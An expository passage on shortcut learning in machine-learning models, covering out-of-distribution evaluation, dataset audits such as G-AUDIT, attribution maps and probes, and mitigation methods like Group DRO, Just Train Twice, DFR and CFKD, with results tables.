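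It is harder to say which data are out of distribution (OOD) for models trained on much of the web. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that older test sets were strictly OOD in style for a network trained on ImageNet. Because that training set was nearly all photographs, a test of sketches measured accuracy on an unfamiliar style. A web-scale training set covers many styles and may include sketches like those in the test, so a good score can come from familiarity and doesn't predict accuracy on a new style.

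*Prediction transfer does not imply reliability transfer in single-cell foundation models*, a 2026 biology study, examines reliability rather than accuracy in large models pretrained on measurements from individual cells. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate when such a model's predictions would be reliable in one biological setting, then applied them in another. Some classifiers transferred well and others poorly, and the result for the same new setting often depended on where the classifier had been trained. Different types of classifier succeeded and failed on much the same pairs of settings, so transfer seems to depend more on the settings than on the type of classifier. This evidence comes from one field and does not show how well anyone can forecast a large language model's accuracy on a new kind of task.

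### Testing in the setting of use

*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, PLOS Biology, 2026) argues that claims about how well models transfer go far beyond the evidence. Its clearest example is a network trained on over 3 million camera-trap pictures from 18 studies across the United States, which was about 97% accurate within its training domain but as little as 36% accurate on other datasets from the same region. The paper also cites work on estimating the posture of birds in flocks, where the models with the best benchmark scores were not the most accurate when people checked the results by hand.

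Their article is a perspective, not a new experiment, and 36% is the worst figure among several datasets. They go on to call most, if not all, current measures of transferability severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses. That is hard to square with the shifts on which a line predicted the accuracy of hundreds of models to within a few points. It fits Camelyon17 and the wildlife cameras better, and someone with a new dataset and no labels can't be sure which kind they have. (The scatter of agreements gives a hint, if the models do not all share a shortcut.)

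O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which they expect a model to work. They also want papers to link to tools that let readers run the model on their own labelled examples. They write that, until better benchmarks exist, the only true evaluation for a deployment is a test on data from that deployment.

A small test of this kind can detect a large failure. If a model's true accuracy at a new site is 36%, 50 randomly chosen labelled pictures will usually give an estimate within about 13 points of that, far below 97%. Estimating an accuracy of 70% to within 3 points takes about 900 pictures. Pictures from one camera are often near-duplicates, though, so 50 frames of the same deer give much less information than 50 independent pictures. A random sample also contains few rare cases. If one picture in a hundred shows a cow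 on sand, 200 labelled pictures will contain about two.

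## Finding out which features a model uses

If a test sample contains only two cows on sand, a good score is weak evidence that a model ignores the background. To find out whether it relies on the background, researchers have to check directly. They can audit the training data before training a model, run a trained model on altered inputs, or examine its internals. Most of these methods work only if someone already suspects the right feature.

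### Auditing the data before training

A network can learn a feature as a shortcut only if the feature helps predict the label in training and the network can detect it from the input. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measure these two properties with a method called G-AUDIT. It takes the inputs, the labels and some recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the year an image was taken, and ranks the attributes by the risk that a model will use them as shortcuts.

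An attribute's utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

In the first cow example, the label carries one bit of uncertainty because cows and camels are equally common. Knowing the background leaves 0.29 bits, so its utility is 0.71, while the utility of shape is 0.53. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for the number of values an attribute can take.)

To measure detectability, the researchers train a separate network to predict the attribute from the input. They then calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values, using only examples the network did not train on.

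This measurement can be wrong if the attribute can be inferred from the label. If malignant lesions are more common in older patients, a network could partly guess age by recognising malignancy, and age would seem detectable even if the picture held no other sign of it. Where the disease causes the appearance, G-AUDIT therefore trains one attribute network on malignant lesions and another on benign ones. Where the inputs affect the outcome, as when a patient's condition affects survival, G-AUDIT uses a single network for everyone, because training a separate network for each outcome would introduce misleading correlations. For example, if wounds and infections can both be fatal, patients who died without a wound are more likely to have had an infection, even if the two are unrelated in the population.

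Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, for the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

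The height of a picture has nothing to do with cancer, and the researchers had resized all the pictures before the audit. They suggest that height and width are proxies for the camera or clinic, which leave other traces in the image. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026), Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gives the example of two clinics with cameras of different quality, one specialising in cancer and the other in general dermatology. The cancer clinic often lays a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth. A model trained on pictures from both clinics can learn to associate rulers and a certain picture quality with cancer, but neither cue helps it assess a smartphone photograph.

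The table of attributes did not include rulers, so the audit could not have ranked them. At best, it could flag an attribute correlated with them, such as image height.

With balanced classes, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to a two-valued cue that predicts the label correctly about 63% of the time. To estimate how much harm such a cue could do, Drenkow and colleagues put an easily visible artificial mark on the pictures and varied how well it predicted the label. They trained a classifier on each version and tested it twice, once with the mark linked to the label as in training and once with the link fully reversed. At the utilities in the table, reversal lowered the AUC by about 0.2. They treat this as an approximate upper limit, because real attributes are harder to detect than the mark and their links may not reverse. However, the limit applies to one attribute at a time, and several weak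 cues can outweigh a strong one when they agree.

The audit also works on text and tables. In medical notes that doctors had labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, since all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature that appeared as a negative number.

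There is some evidence that the ranking is related to what models learn. To test an earlier version of the method, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) inserted artefacts into images and trained hundreds of models. They report in *Data AUDIT* that the screening reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts that biased the models.

Utility and detectability resemble Hermann and colleagues' predictivity and availability, and have the advantage that researchers can measure them before training the model in question. But researchers measure detectability by training a network to find only that attribute, so it does not measure how quickly another network would pick up the attribute while learning to recognise cancer.

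G-AUDIT can also miss shortcuts that depend on two attributes together. Suppose one hospital puts a metal marker only on X-rays of ill patients, another puts it only on X-rays of healthy patients, and the two hospitals have equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. Neither the marker nor the hospital predicts illness by itself, so both have zero utility, but together they determine the label, as the first two numbers did in the XOR problem. Drenkow and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that any attribute related to the label has some utility of its own.

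The intended feature should score high on both utility and detectability, so high scores do not make an attribute a shortcut. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut or the intended feature.

### Breaking the suspected correlation

Once there is a model, the simplest test is stratified evaluation, which compares accuracy between groups, as with Waterbirds. It needs only test examples labelled with the suspected feature. The trouble is that the groups may differ in other ways. The Jerusalem Post describes a model that had learned to associate doctors' skin markings with malignant lesions and gave 40% more false positives on pictures with markings. If doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them, we would expect more false alarms on marked lesions even from a model that ignored the ink. (The subgroup tests in cancer pathology have a similar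 limit, since a fall in accuracy there did not show that a model used only the correlated marker.)

Editing the input avoids this problem, because each picture serves as its own comparison. But editing changes more than the suspected feature. Suppose somebody cuts the cows out of a set of photographs and pastes them onto other backgrounds, with these invented results:

| Pictures of cows | "Cow" | "Camel" | Other answers |
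|---|---|---|---|
| Original, on grass | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Pasted onto different grass | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Pasted onto sand | 70% | 16% | 14% |

Pasting the cows onto sand lowers accuracy by 25 points, but pasting them onto different grass lowers it by 15. Cut edges or mismatched lighting probably explain those 15 points. The other 10 are better evidence of a background shortcut, especially as the extra mistakes are all "camel" labels, but the model might be responding to the sand's colour, its texture or the lack of green. The test also can't be used to estimate accuracy on photographs of cows on real beaches, which have natural shadows and no cut edges.

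A model can use a feature even if a test shows no drop in accuracy when that feature changes. The classifier with weights (9, 1) on shape and background gives a cow on grass a score of 10 and a cow on sand a score of 8, so it labels both as cows. For a half-hidden cow whose shape registers at a tenth of the usual strength, the scores are 1.9 on grass and −0.1 on sand, so the classifier mislabels the cow on sand.

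Researchers can detect this kind of reliance by comparing a model's scores, as well as its answers, on counterfactual pairs (two inputs that differ only in the suspected feature). Here the score differs by 2 in every pair, which is twice the weight on the background. Counting how many answers change also helps. If sand turns 10 out of 100 answers from right to wrong and another 10 from wrong to right, a fifth of the answers have changed but accuracy stays the same.

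Some features are hard to edit on their own. For example, nobody knows how to add microsatellite instability to a tumour in a photograph while leaving the rest of the tissue unchanged. In such cases researchers can sometimes alter the training data instead. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* describes such a procedure for programs that predict which pairs of proteins interact. After a test on independent data has raised a suspicion, researchers modify the training data or the model and compare the new performance with the old. If they suspect, for example, that a program has only memorised which proteins have many partners, they could replace each protein's description with an arbitrary code and train the program again. If it does just as well, its score is not evidence that it uses the biology in the descriptions.

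### Maps of the input

An attribution map assigns each part of a single input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. It can be computed without first choosing a feature to test. This is simple for a linear classifier, where each contribution is a weight times a value. With weights (1, 9), the cow on sand gets +1 from shape and −9 from background, for a total score of −8.

A deep network has no such fixed weights. One common method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input x′, often a black image, and changes it gradually into the real input x. The attribution of pixel i is

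(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

and the attributions of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). Layer-wise relevance propagation, another common method, starts from the output and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Either way, the result is usually drawn as a heatmap over the picture.

The choice of neutral input affects the attributions. If that input is black, the first factor is zero for every black pixel, so a black marker on an X-ray gets no attribution even if the network depends on it.

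An attribution map also shows where a cue is without showing which property of those pixels the network used. In the stars-and-moons pictures, assuming the canvas is black, only the white pixels can receive attribution. The map would trace the star, and a viewer would conclude that the network had recognised its shape when it had used only its position. Similarly, a heatmap that covers the cat with elephant skin looks right, even though the network answered "Indian elephant". If the skin had been a cat's, the same heatmap would have given no reason to suspect that the network was relying on skin texture.

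Heatmaps work best when the shortcut is in a part of the image where the intended feature cannot be. The standard example is a horse classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). The heatmaps for some horse pictures highlighted a copyright tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the dataset's horse pictures. The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing images. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

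Somebody still has to look at the right heatmaps, and a dataset may produce thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them automatically:

1. Compute an attribution map for every picture of a class.
2. Reduce the maps to a common size.
3. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Look at a few pictures from each group and work out what the model responds to there.

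A tag that is always in the same corner gives similar maps that differ from the rest, so those maps form their own group. A ruler that can lie at any angle on any side of a lesion would be harder to find this way, as would a shortcut present in only a few pictures. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups.

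### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues raised a more general objection in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models that verifiably relied on artefacts they had planted, then tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for. Attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are not visible as objects, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also wrongly suggest that a model relied on an artefact.

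The horse classifier only partly shows that heatmaps can reveal which features a model uses, because its tag was a visible object in an odd place and so was easy to spot. Clustering makes it more likely that somebody will look at a suspicious heatmap, but that person still has to recognise the cue. This is harder when the cue is blur, because the heatmap may just cover the background or the animal.

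Counterfactual explainers, as Delzer and Bender describe them, construct a minimally changed version of an input that would flip the model's decision. If sharpening the background changes the model's answer from "cow" to "camel", a viewer can see the difference without having thought of blur beforehand. The method can reveal only cues that the program making the changes is able to draw. If that program learned from pictures in which grass and cows appear together, it may change both at once.

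### Two networks for the same alloy

Maps are more reliable when experts already know where the signal must be, as in a Case Western Reserve University study of metals. Redad Mehdi and colleagues published the study in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*. X-rays that pass through a crystalline material produce a pattern with bright peaks (Bragg reflections) at angles that depend on the spacing of the atoms. The researchers trained two networks to estimate from such patterns how much of the titanium alloy Ti–6Al–4V was in each of two crystal forms.

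Researchers fine-tuned two networks on 250 experimental diffraction patterns. Both had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and one had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The two reached similarly high accuracy in conventional tests, but robustness tests and attention maps indicated that the network trained without simulations relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections.

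Noise can predict composition if, for example, diffraction patterns from the same piece of metal share an exposure time. A random split would then put the same clue in both the training and test sets. Physicists know where the Bragg reflections belong, so a saliency map that highlights the areas between them is immediately suspicious, whereas dermatologists have no such rule for which pixels of a lesion should matter. The robustness tests are important here too, because Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps can raise false alarms.

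The result also fits the idea that pretraining changes which features are easy to learn. But networks can differ because of the random seed alone, so the simulations are convincing only if the contrast holds across repeated runs.

### Features a network contains but does not use

Researchers with access to a network's activations can test whether a feature is present in them by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the activations. Training one requires examples labelled with the feature. A successful probe shows that the feature can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

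Suppose the last layer of a cow classifier contains two numbers, s for shape and b for background, and the output is s. A probe can recover the background perfectly from b, but changing b would not change the output.

Drenkow and colleagues' skin classifier may well encode a feature it does not use. They removed its last layer, froze the rest and trained a new last layer to predict each attribute. For skin colour it reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.63, although skin colour had a utility of 0.000 in the training data, so the network had no direct reason to use it. They also describe an earlier study of language models trained on the medical notes, in which the patient's sex was the only demographic attribute decodable above baseline. This was in the task about patients' credibility, where all the attributes had fairly low utility.

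One reason is that networks pass on much of what is in their input. In the intensive-care data, the attributes that were easiest to detect in the raw records were mostly also the easiest to decode from a trained network, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92 depending on the model type. Probing a trained network therefore largely repeats the data audit. Linear classifiers can even read some features from an untrained network, which cannot have learned to use them.

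*SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for auditing medical image models, found a single direction in one network's activations for 1,491 chest X-rays that separated male from female patients almost completely. This does not by itself show that a diagnosis made from those activations depends on sex. In a separate test on artificial data, three of twelve detection methods reported a shortcut where there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree that a shortcut was present removed these false alarms, but it would have missed a small planted effect that only five methods detected.

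To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature inside the network, by removing or adding to the direction that a probe found, and see whether the output changes. If shape and background agree in every picture used to train the probe, a probe for background may learn the direction s + b, because shape and background predict the label equally well. Removing that direction when the network processes ordinary pictures removes shape along with background, which disrupts the output even of a classifier that uses only shape. Training the probe on pictures where shape and background conflict, such as cows on sand, avoids this problem.

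Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, a large language model. They did not need to guess the feature in advance, because comparing the model before and after fine-tuning gave them a list of candidates. This kind of comparison is not possible for a shortcut that a model acquired in pretraining, unless the developers have kept an earlier copy that lacks it.

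## Training methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts

When designers know or suspect that a model relies on a shortcut, they can change how they train it. Most methods give more influence to the examples in which the shortcut fails, and they differ in how much somebody must tell them about the shortcut. Waterbirds has become a standard test because its designers recorded the background of every picture. These are the numbers of training pictures in each group:

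| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures, or 95%. Using standard training (ERM), Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% average accuracy on test pictures but 60.0% in the worst group.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

The 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little to the average loss that ERM minimises. Sagawa and colleagues used the dataset to test group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

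minimise over θ: the largest of the group losses L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the n_g examples in group g

Training only on the current worst group would make the network lurch from one group to another. The algorithm therefore keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η·L_g), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss Σ q_g·L_g.

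With η = 0.01, the weight of a group with a loss of 2 grows by about 1.9% per step relative to the weight of a group with a loss of 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, the ratio of the first weight to the second would be 6.7 times as large after 100 steps.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training picture, and its loss function alone is not enough. A large network can memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves almost no difference between groups for the method to correct. Under these conditions, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which made memorising harder, it reached 84.6%. The same penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, presumably because a network that cannot memorise the exceptions gets them wrong unless the loss gives them more weight.

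Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With this adjustment, the model reached 90.5% accuracy in the worst group and 93.7% on average.

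Training a model to minimise the worst loss among a list of groups protects only the groups on that list. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that any division of the data contains at least one group that is risky to leave out. If that group is omitted, either empirical risk minimisation (ERM) already minimises the worst loss among the remaining groups, or some solution that does so has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group. They stress that this need not hold for every group.

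### Upweighting a first model's errors

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs no group labels for the training pictures. It uses a first model's mistakes to guess which pictures are exceptions:

1. Train a model with ERM, stop early, and collect the set E of training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model on the same data, counting each example in E λ times: minimise λ·Σ ℓᵢ over the examples in E, plus Σ ℓᵢ over the rest.

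If the first model classified pictures by background alone, E would contain exactly the 240 exceptions, and a λ of about 19 would give them the same total weight as the other 4,555 pictures. At a λ of 100, the background would predict the correct label in only 16% of the weighted data, so the second model could lower its loss by learning the shortcut in reverse. If the first model trained for too long, it would fit every picture and E would be empty. The method therefore depends on choosing λ well and stopping the first model's training at the right time.

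Liu and colleagues made these choices using validation images with known backgrounds. They reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group and 93.3% on average. Their ERM baseline, tuned the same way, scored 72.6% in the worst group, so the method gained about 14 points. Comparing it with the original 60.0% would overstate the gain as 27 points.

Much of the gain can disappear when there are no group labels for tuning. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained networks from random weights and tuned them only on class-balanced validation accuracy. Just Train Twice then scored 32.9% in the worst Waterbirds group, against 32.2% for ERM, and 42.1% on the celebrity photographs, against 50.5%. Gourabathina and colleagues also found that, without group labels, Just Train Twice could do substantially worse than ERM on records of heart patients.

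### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a simpler repair, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and record the features h(x) that the frozen layers compute.
3. Take equally many examples from every group and fit a new last layer to them: minimise over w and c: Σ ℓ(w·h(xᵢ) + c, yᵢ), plus a penalty on w.

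The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced set of all four groups contains 532. Using data from the validation set, the method reached 92.9% accuracy on the worst group.

| Method | Where it needs background labels | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | nowhere | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Just Train Twice | validation pictures, for tuning | 93.3% | 86.7% |
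| Group DRO | all training and validation pictures | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | a few hundred pictures for the last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The figures come from different studies, so differences of a point or two mean little. All three corrections lower average accuracy by a few points. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, but the averages weight each combination of bird and background by its share of the training pictures, so using the background still raises a model's average accuracy.

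The success of DFR also suggests that the Waterbirds network trained with ERM had learned the intended feature but given it too little weight. A last layer can only combine features that earlier layers already compute, so the frozen layers must have computed features of the birds as well as the backgrounds. In the first cow example, balanced data would lower the background's log-odds from 2.94 to zero and leave shape's at 2.20, so the new last layer would give the background no weight.

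That conclusion may not apply to every network. These networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains dozens of bird species, so the features may have come from pretraining. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, however, networks trained from random weights showed no sign of using the complex feature, and a new last layer cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded.

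### One classifier for every environment

Sometimes nobody can label the shortcut, but the data come from several known sources, such as hospitals. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) treats each source as an environment e. It assumes that the intended feature has the same relation to the answer everywhere and that a shortcut's relation varies. The method looks for a representation Φ of the input for which one classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

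minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w′∘Φ) over all w′ in every environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Their test used the coloured digits that Pezeshki and colleagues later reused. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment, while colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Shape's log-odds are 1.10 in both, but colour's are 1.39 and 2.20, so no single weight on colour is best in both environments and the constraint excludes colour.

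Checking this constraint exactly is very hard, so the method fixes w at 1 and penalises the squared gradient of each Rₑ with respect to w, which is zero when 1 is already the best value of w. When colour predicted the label only 10% of the time, this version reached 66.9% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for a network given only grey digits.

Two training environments can be enough for invariant risk minimization when there is only one shortcut feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear model, the method can fail unless there are more environments than shortcut features. Suppose photographs of cows average 2 for grass and 1 for fences on one farm, and 1 for grass and 2 for fences on another. Camels have the same averages with a minus sign, and the noise is equal on both farms. Neither feature is stable,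 but their sum averages 3 for cows on both farms, so the same weight on the sum is best on both. The method can therefore keep the sum as an invariant feature. On a third farm, where cows average −1 for both features, the sum will point to the wrong animal.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the invariant solution on almost all training data but behaves like empirical risk minimization (ERM) on data that differ enough from the training data. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on the training objective without being invariant in use.

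In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared training methods meant to generalize to unfamiliar domains, using the same networks, data augmentation and tuning effort for each. Across seven datasets, no method beat carefully tuned empirical risk minimization by more than about one percentage point on average. They argue that such a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings without data from the unfamiliar domains.

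Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result is compatible with the large gains on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds methods used labels for the shortcut, and the test measured accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails. The datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used mostly lack both shortcut labels and a test of this kind, and Salaudeen and colleagues have since argued that many such benchmarks cannot reveal reliance on shortcuts. Still, empirical risk minimisation remains hard to beat when the shortcut is unknown.

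### Penalties on the weights

A penalty on a model's weights requires no groups or environments, and designers often hope that it will remove shortcuts along with other unnecessary features. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied whether it does so in a linear layer whose inputs are known causes of the answer, unknown causes and shortcuts. The standard penalties apply only to the weights on the unknown causes and shortcuts, because the designers trust the known causes. The L1 penalty is the sum of these weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares.

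A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Let the answer be y = u₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are unknown causes, and let the shortcut be s = u₁ + u₂ plus a trace of noise. With plenty of data and no penalty, the model gives s no weight, because the noise makes it slightly worse than the causes. A light penalty changes this:

| Penalty | Weight on u₁ | Weight on u₂ | Weight on s |
|---|---|---|---|
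| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

L1 favours the shortcut because the penalty for one weight of 1 is half the penalty for two. L2 divides the weight but still gives the shortcut twice as much as either cause. Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations with a shortcut linked to unknown causes. L1 put all the weight on the shortcut, L2 spread it, and both increased the model's dependence on the shortcut. The L2 result contradicts their proposition that L2 never increases a shortcut's weight. L2 shrinks the weights taken together, but one weight can grow while others shrink.

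A third penalty divides each squared weight by an estimate of that feature's causal effect on the answer. It worked in these simulations, but the researchers had set this estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, so they had already built into the penalty which feature the model should avoid.

All the penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes, since the model could then get the same information from features with little or no penalty. But in a small neural network, the penalties failed even in this case. On pairs of sentences where negation was the shortcut, a penalty strong enough to reduce reliance on negation also reduced accuracy on test data.

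### Five methods with very few exceptions

The Waterbirds results come from fairly plentiful validation data, with at least 133 pictures in every group. Delzer and Bender tested which methods still work when exceptions to the shortcut are extremely rare. They cut four datasets down to 800 training and 200 validation pictures each, and made two versions of each dataset. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of pictures, which left two rare groups with 8 training and 2 validation pictures each. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was evenly split within one class, and only the other class had a rare group. A fifth dataset, of 1,507 ovarian follicles, kept its natural correlation between the follicle's size and its stage of growth.

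For each of the nine resulting datasets, they trained one ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM, and each method then had to repair it. Besides DFR and Group DRO, they tested three methods that build on techniques for explaining models:

- P-ClArC uses labelled examples to estimate the direction v (of length 1) along which the shortcut changes the activations a in one layer. It then replaces a with a − v·(vᵀ(a − z)), where z is the average activation without the shortcut, so every input has the same value along v.
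- RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and adds λ·(∇ₐf·v)² to the loss, which penalises the network if its output f changes when the activations move along v.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to change each picture slightly until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges the result.

On Waterbirds, the generator in CFKD might replace the water behind a waterbird with land, and the network would change its prediction to "landbird". The teacher would still label the bird a waterbird, so the new picture would join the training set as a waterbird on land. This adds examples to a group that has few. According to Delzer and Bender, CFKD has worked even when the training set had no exceptions to the shortcut, a case in which the other four methods cannot run.

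The table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. In these results, the four methods that need group labels used the true labels.

| Task and shortcut | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (symmetric) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| The same (asymmetric) | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
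| Smiling; watermark (symmetric) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| The same (asymmetric) | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair; gender (symmetric) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| The same (asymmetric) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tumour; hospital's stain (symmetric) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| The same (asymmetric) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
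| Follicle stage; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

CFKD was the most consistent, with the best result on six of the nine datasets. Its lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it averaged 63.4% against 60.5% for RR-ClArC and came first on four datasets. On the asymmetric tumour images, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not determine why, because judging whether altered tissue looks realistic requires a pathologist.

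Some of the study's conditions favoured CFKD. The method is meant to have a human expert as its teacher, but the study used a network trained on data with equal groups. This gave CFKD indirect information about the exceptions, which the other methods did not have. Bender is also first author on the paper that introduced CFKD, so it would be useful for another research team to repeat the study.

DFR had to reuse training pictures, usually 32 of them. The networks had already fitted almost all of these, so training on them again could hardly change the last layer. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 pictures and the network had not fitted them all, it gained ten points. Group DRO was also used to repair a trained network instead of training one from the start. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how either method performs when plenty of labelled data is available.

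Group labels were the main practical obstacle. Every method except CFKD needs them, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps. They got no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. Only 20% of the pictures that SpRAy assigned to one rare group in the smiling task belonged there. On some tissue pictures, SpRAy picked out a black bar at the edge instead of the colour of the stain. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew most clusters by hand, already knowing which shortcut to look for. On the follicles, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network.

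The tiny validation groups also made model selection unreliable. A symmetric dataset has four validation pictures from rare groups. A model that guesses on these pictures gets all four right one time in sixteen, so among 20 independent models that guess, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right. Methods with many settings to try are affected most. RR-ClArC scored 79.6% on the symmetric squares with the true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's almost identical ones, probably because of luck in choosing a model. Differences of a few points in the table are therefore not reliable, though chance is unlikely to explain CFKD's average gain of 19 points.

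### Modelling the input instead of the label

The methods so far correct a discriminative classifier, which learns the probability of the class given the input, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns how inputs of each class look, p(x | y), and applies Bayes' rule:

predicted class = the y that maximises p(x | y)·p(y)

For images, Li and colleagues use diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise added to a picture, given the picture's class. To classify a picture, they add noise to it, have the model predict the noise once for each class, and choose the class with the smallest average error. For text, they put a class marker at the start and choose the class whose marker makes the text most probable.

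A discriminative classifier can bring its loss close to zero on most Waterbirds pictures by detecting water, after which gradient starvation slows further learning. A generative model must also account for the bird, because the bird is part of the picture. When Li and colleagues measured gradients on a collection of online comments, the discriminative model's gradients soon vanished for most examples, while the generative model's stayed roughly level. Training a discriminative model to also model the text without its class did not help, so learning more about the input was not enough.

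The table gives accuracy in the worst group, except for tumour slides, where it gives accuracy at a new hospital. None of the methods used group labels in training or tuning. The other methods include Just Train Twice and a version of DFR that balances only the classes.

| Data | ERM | Best of three other methods | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Celebrities, hair colour | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
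| Tumour slides | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

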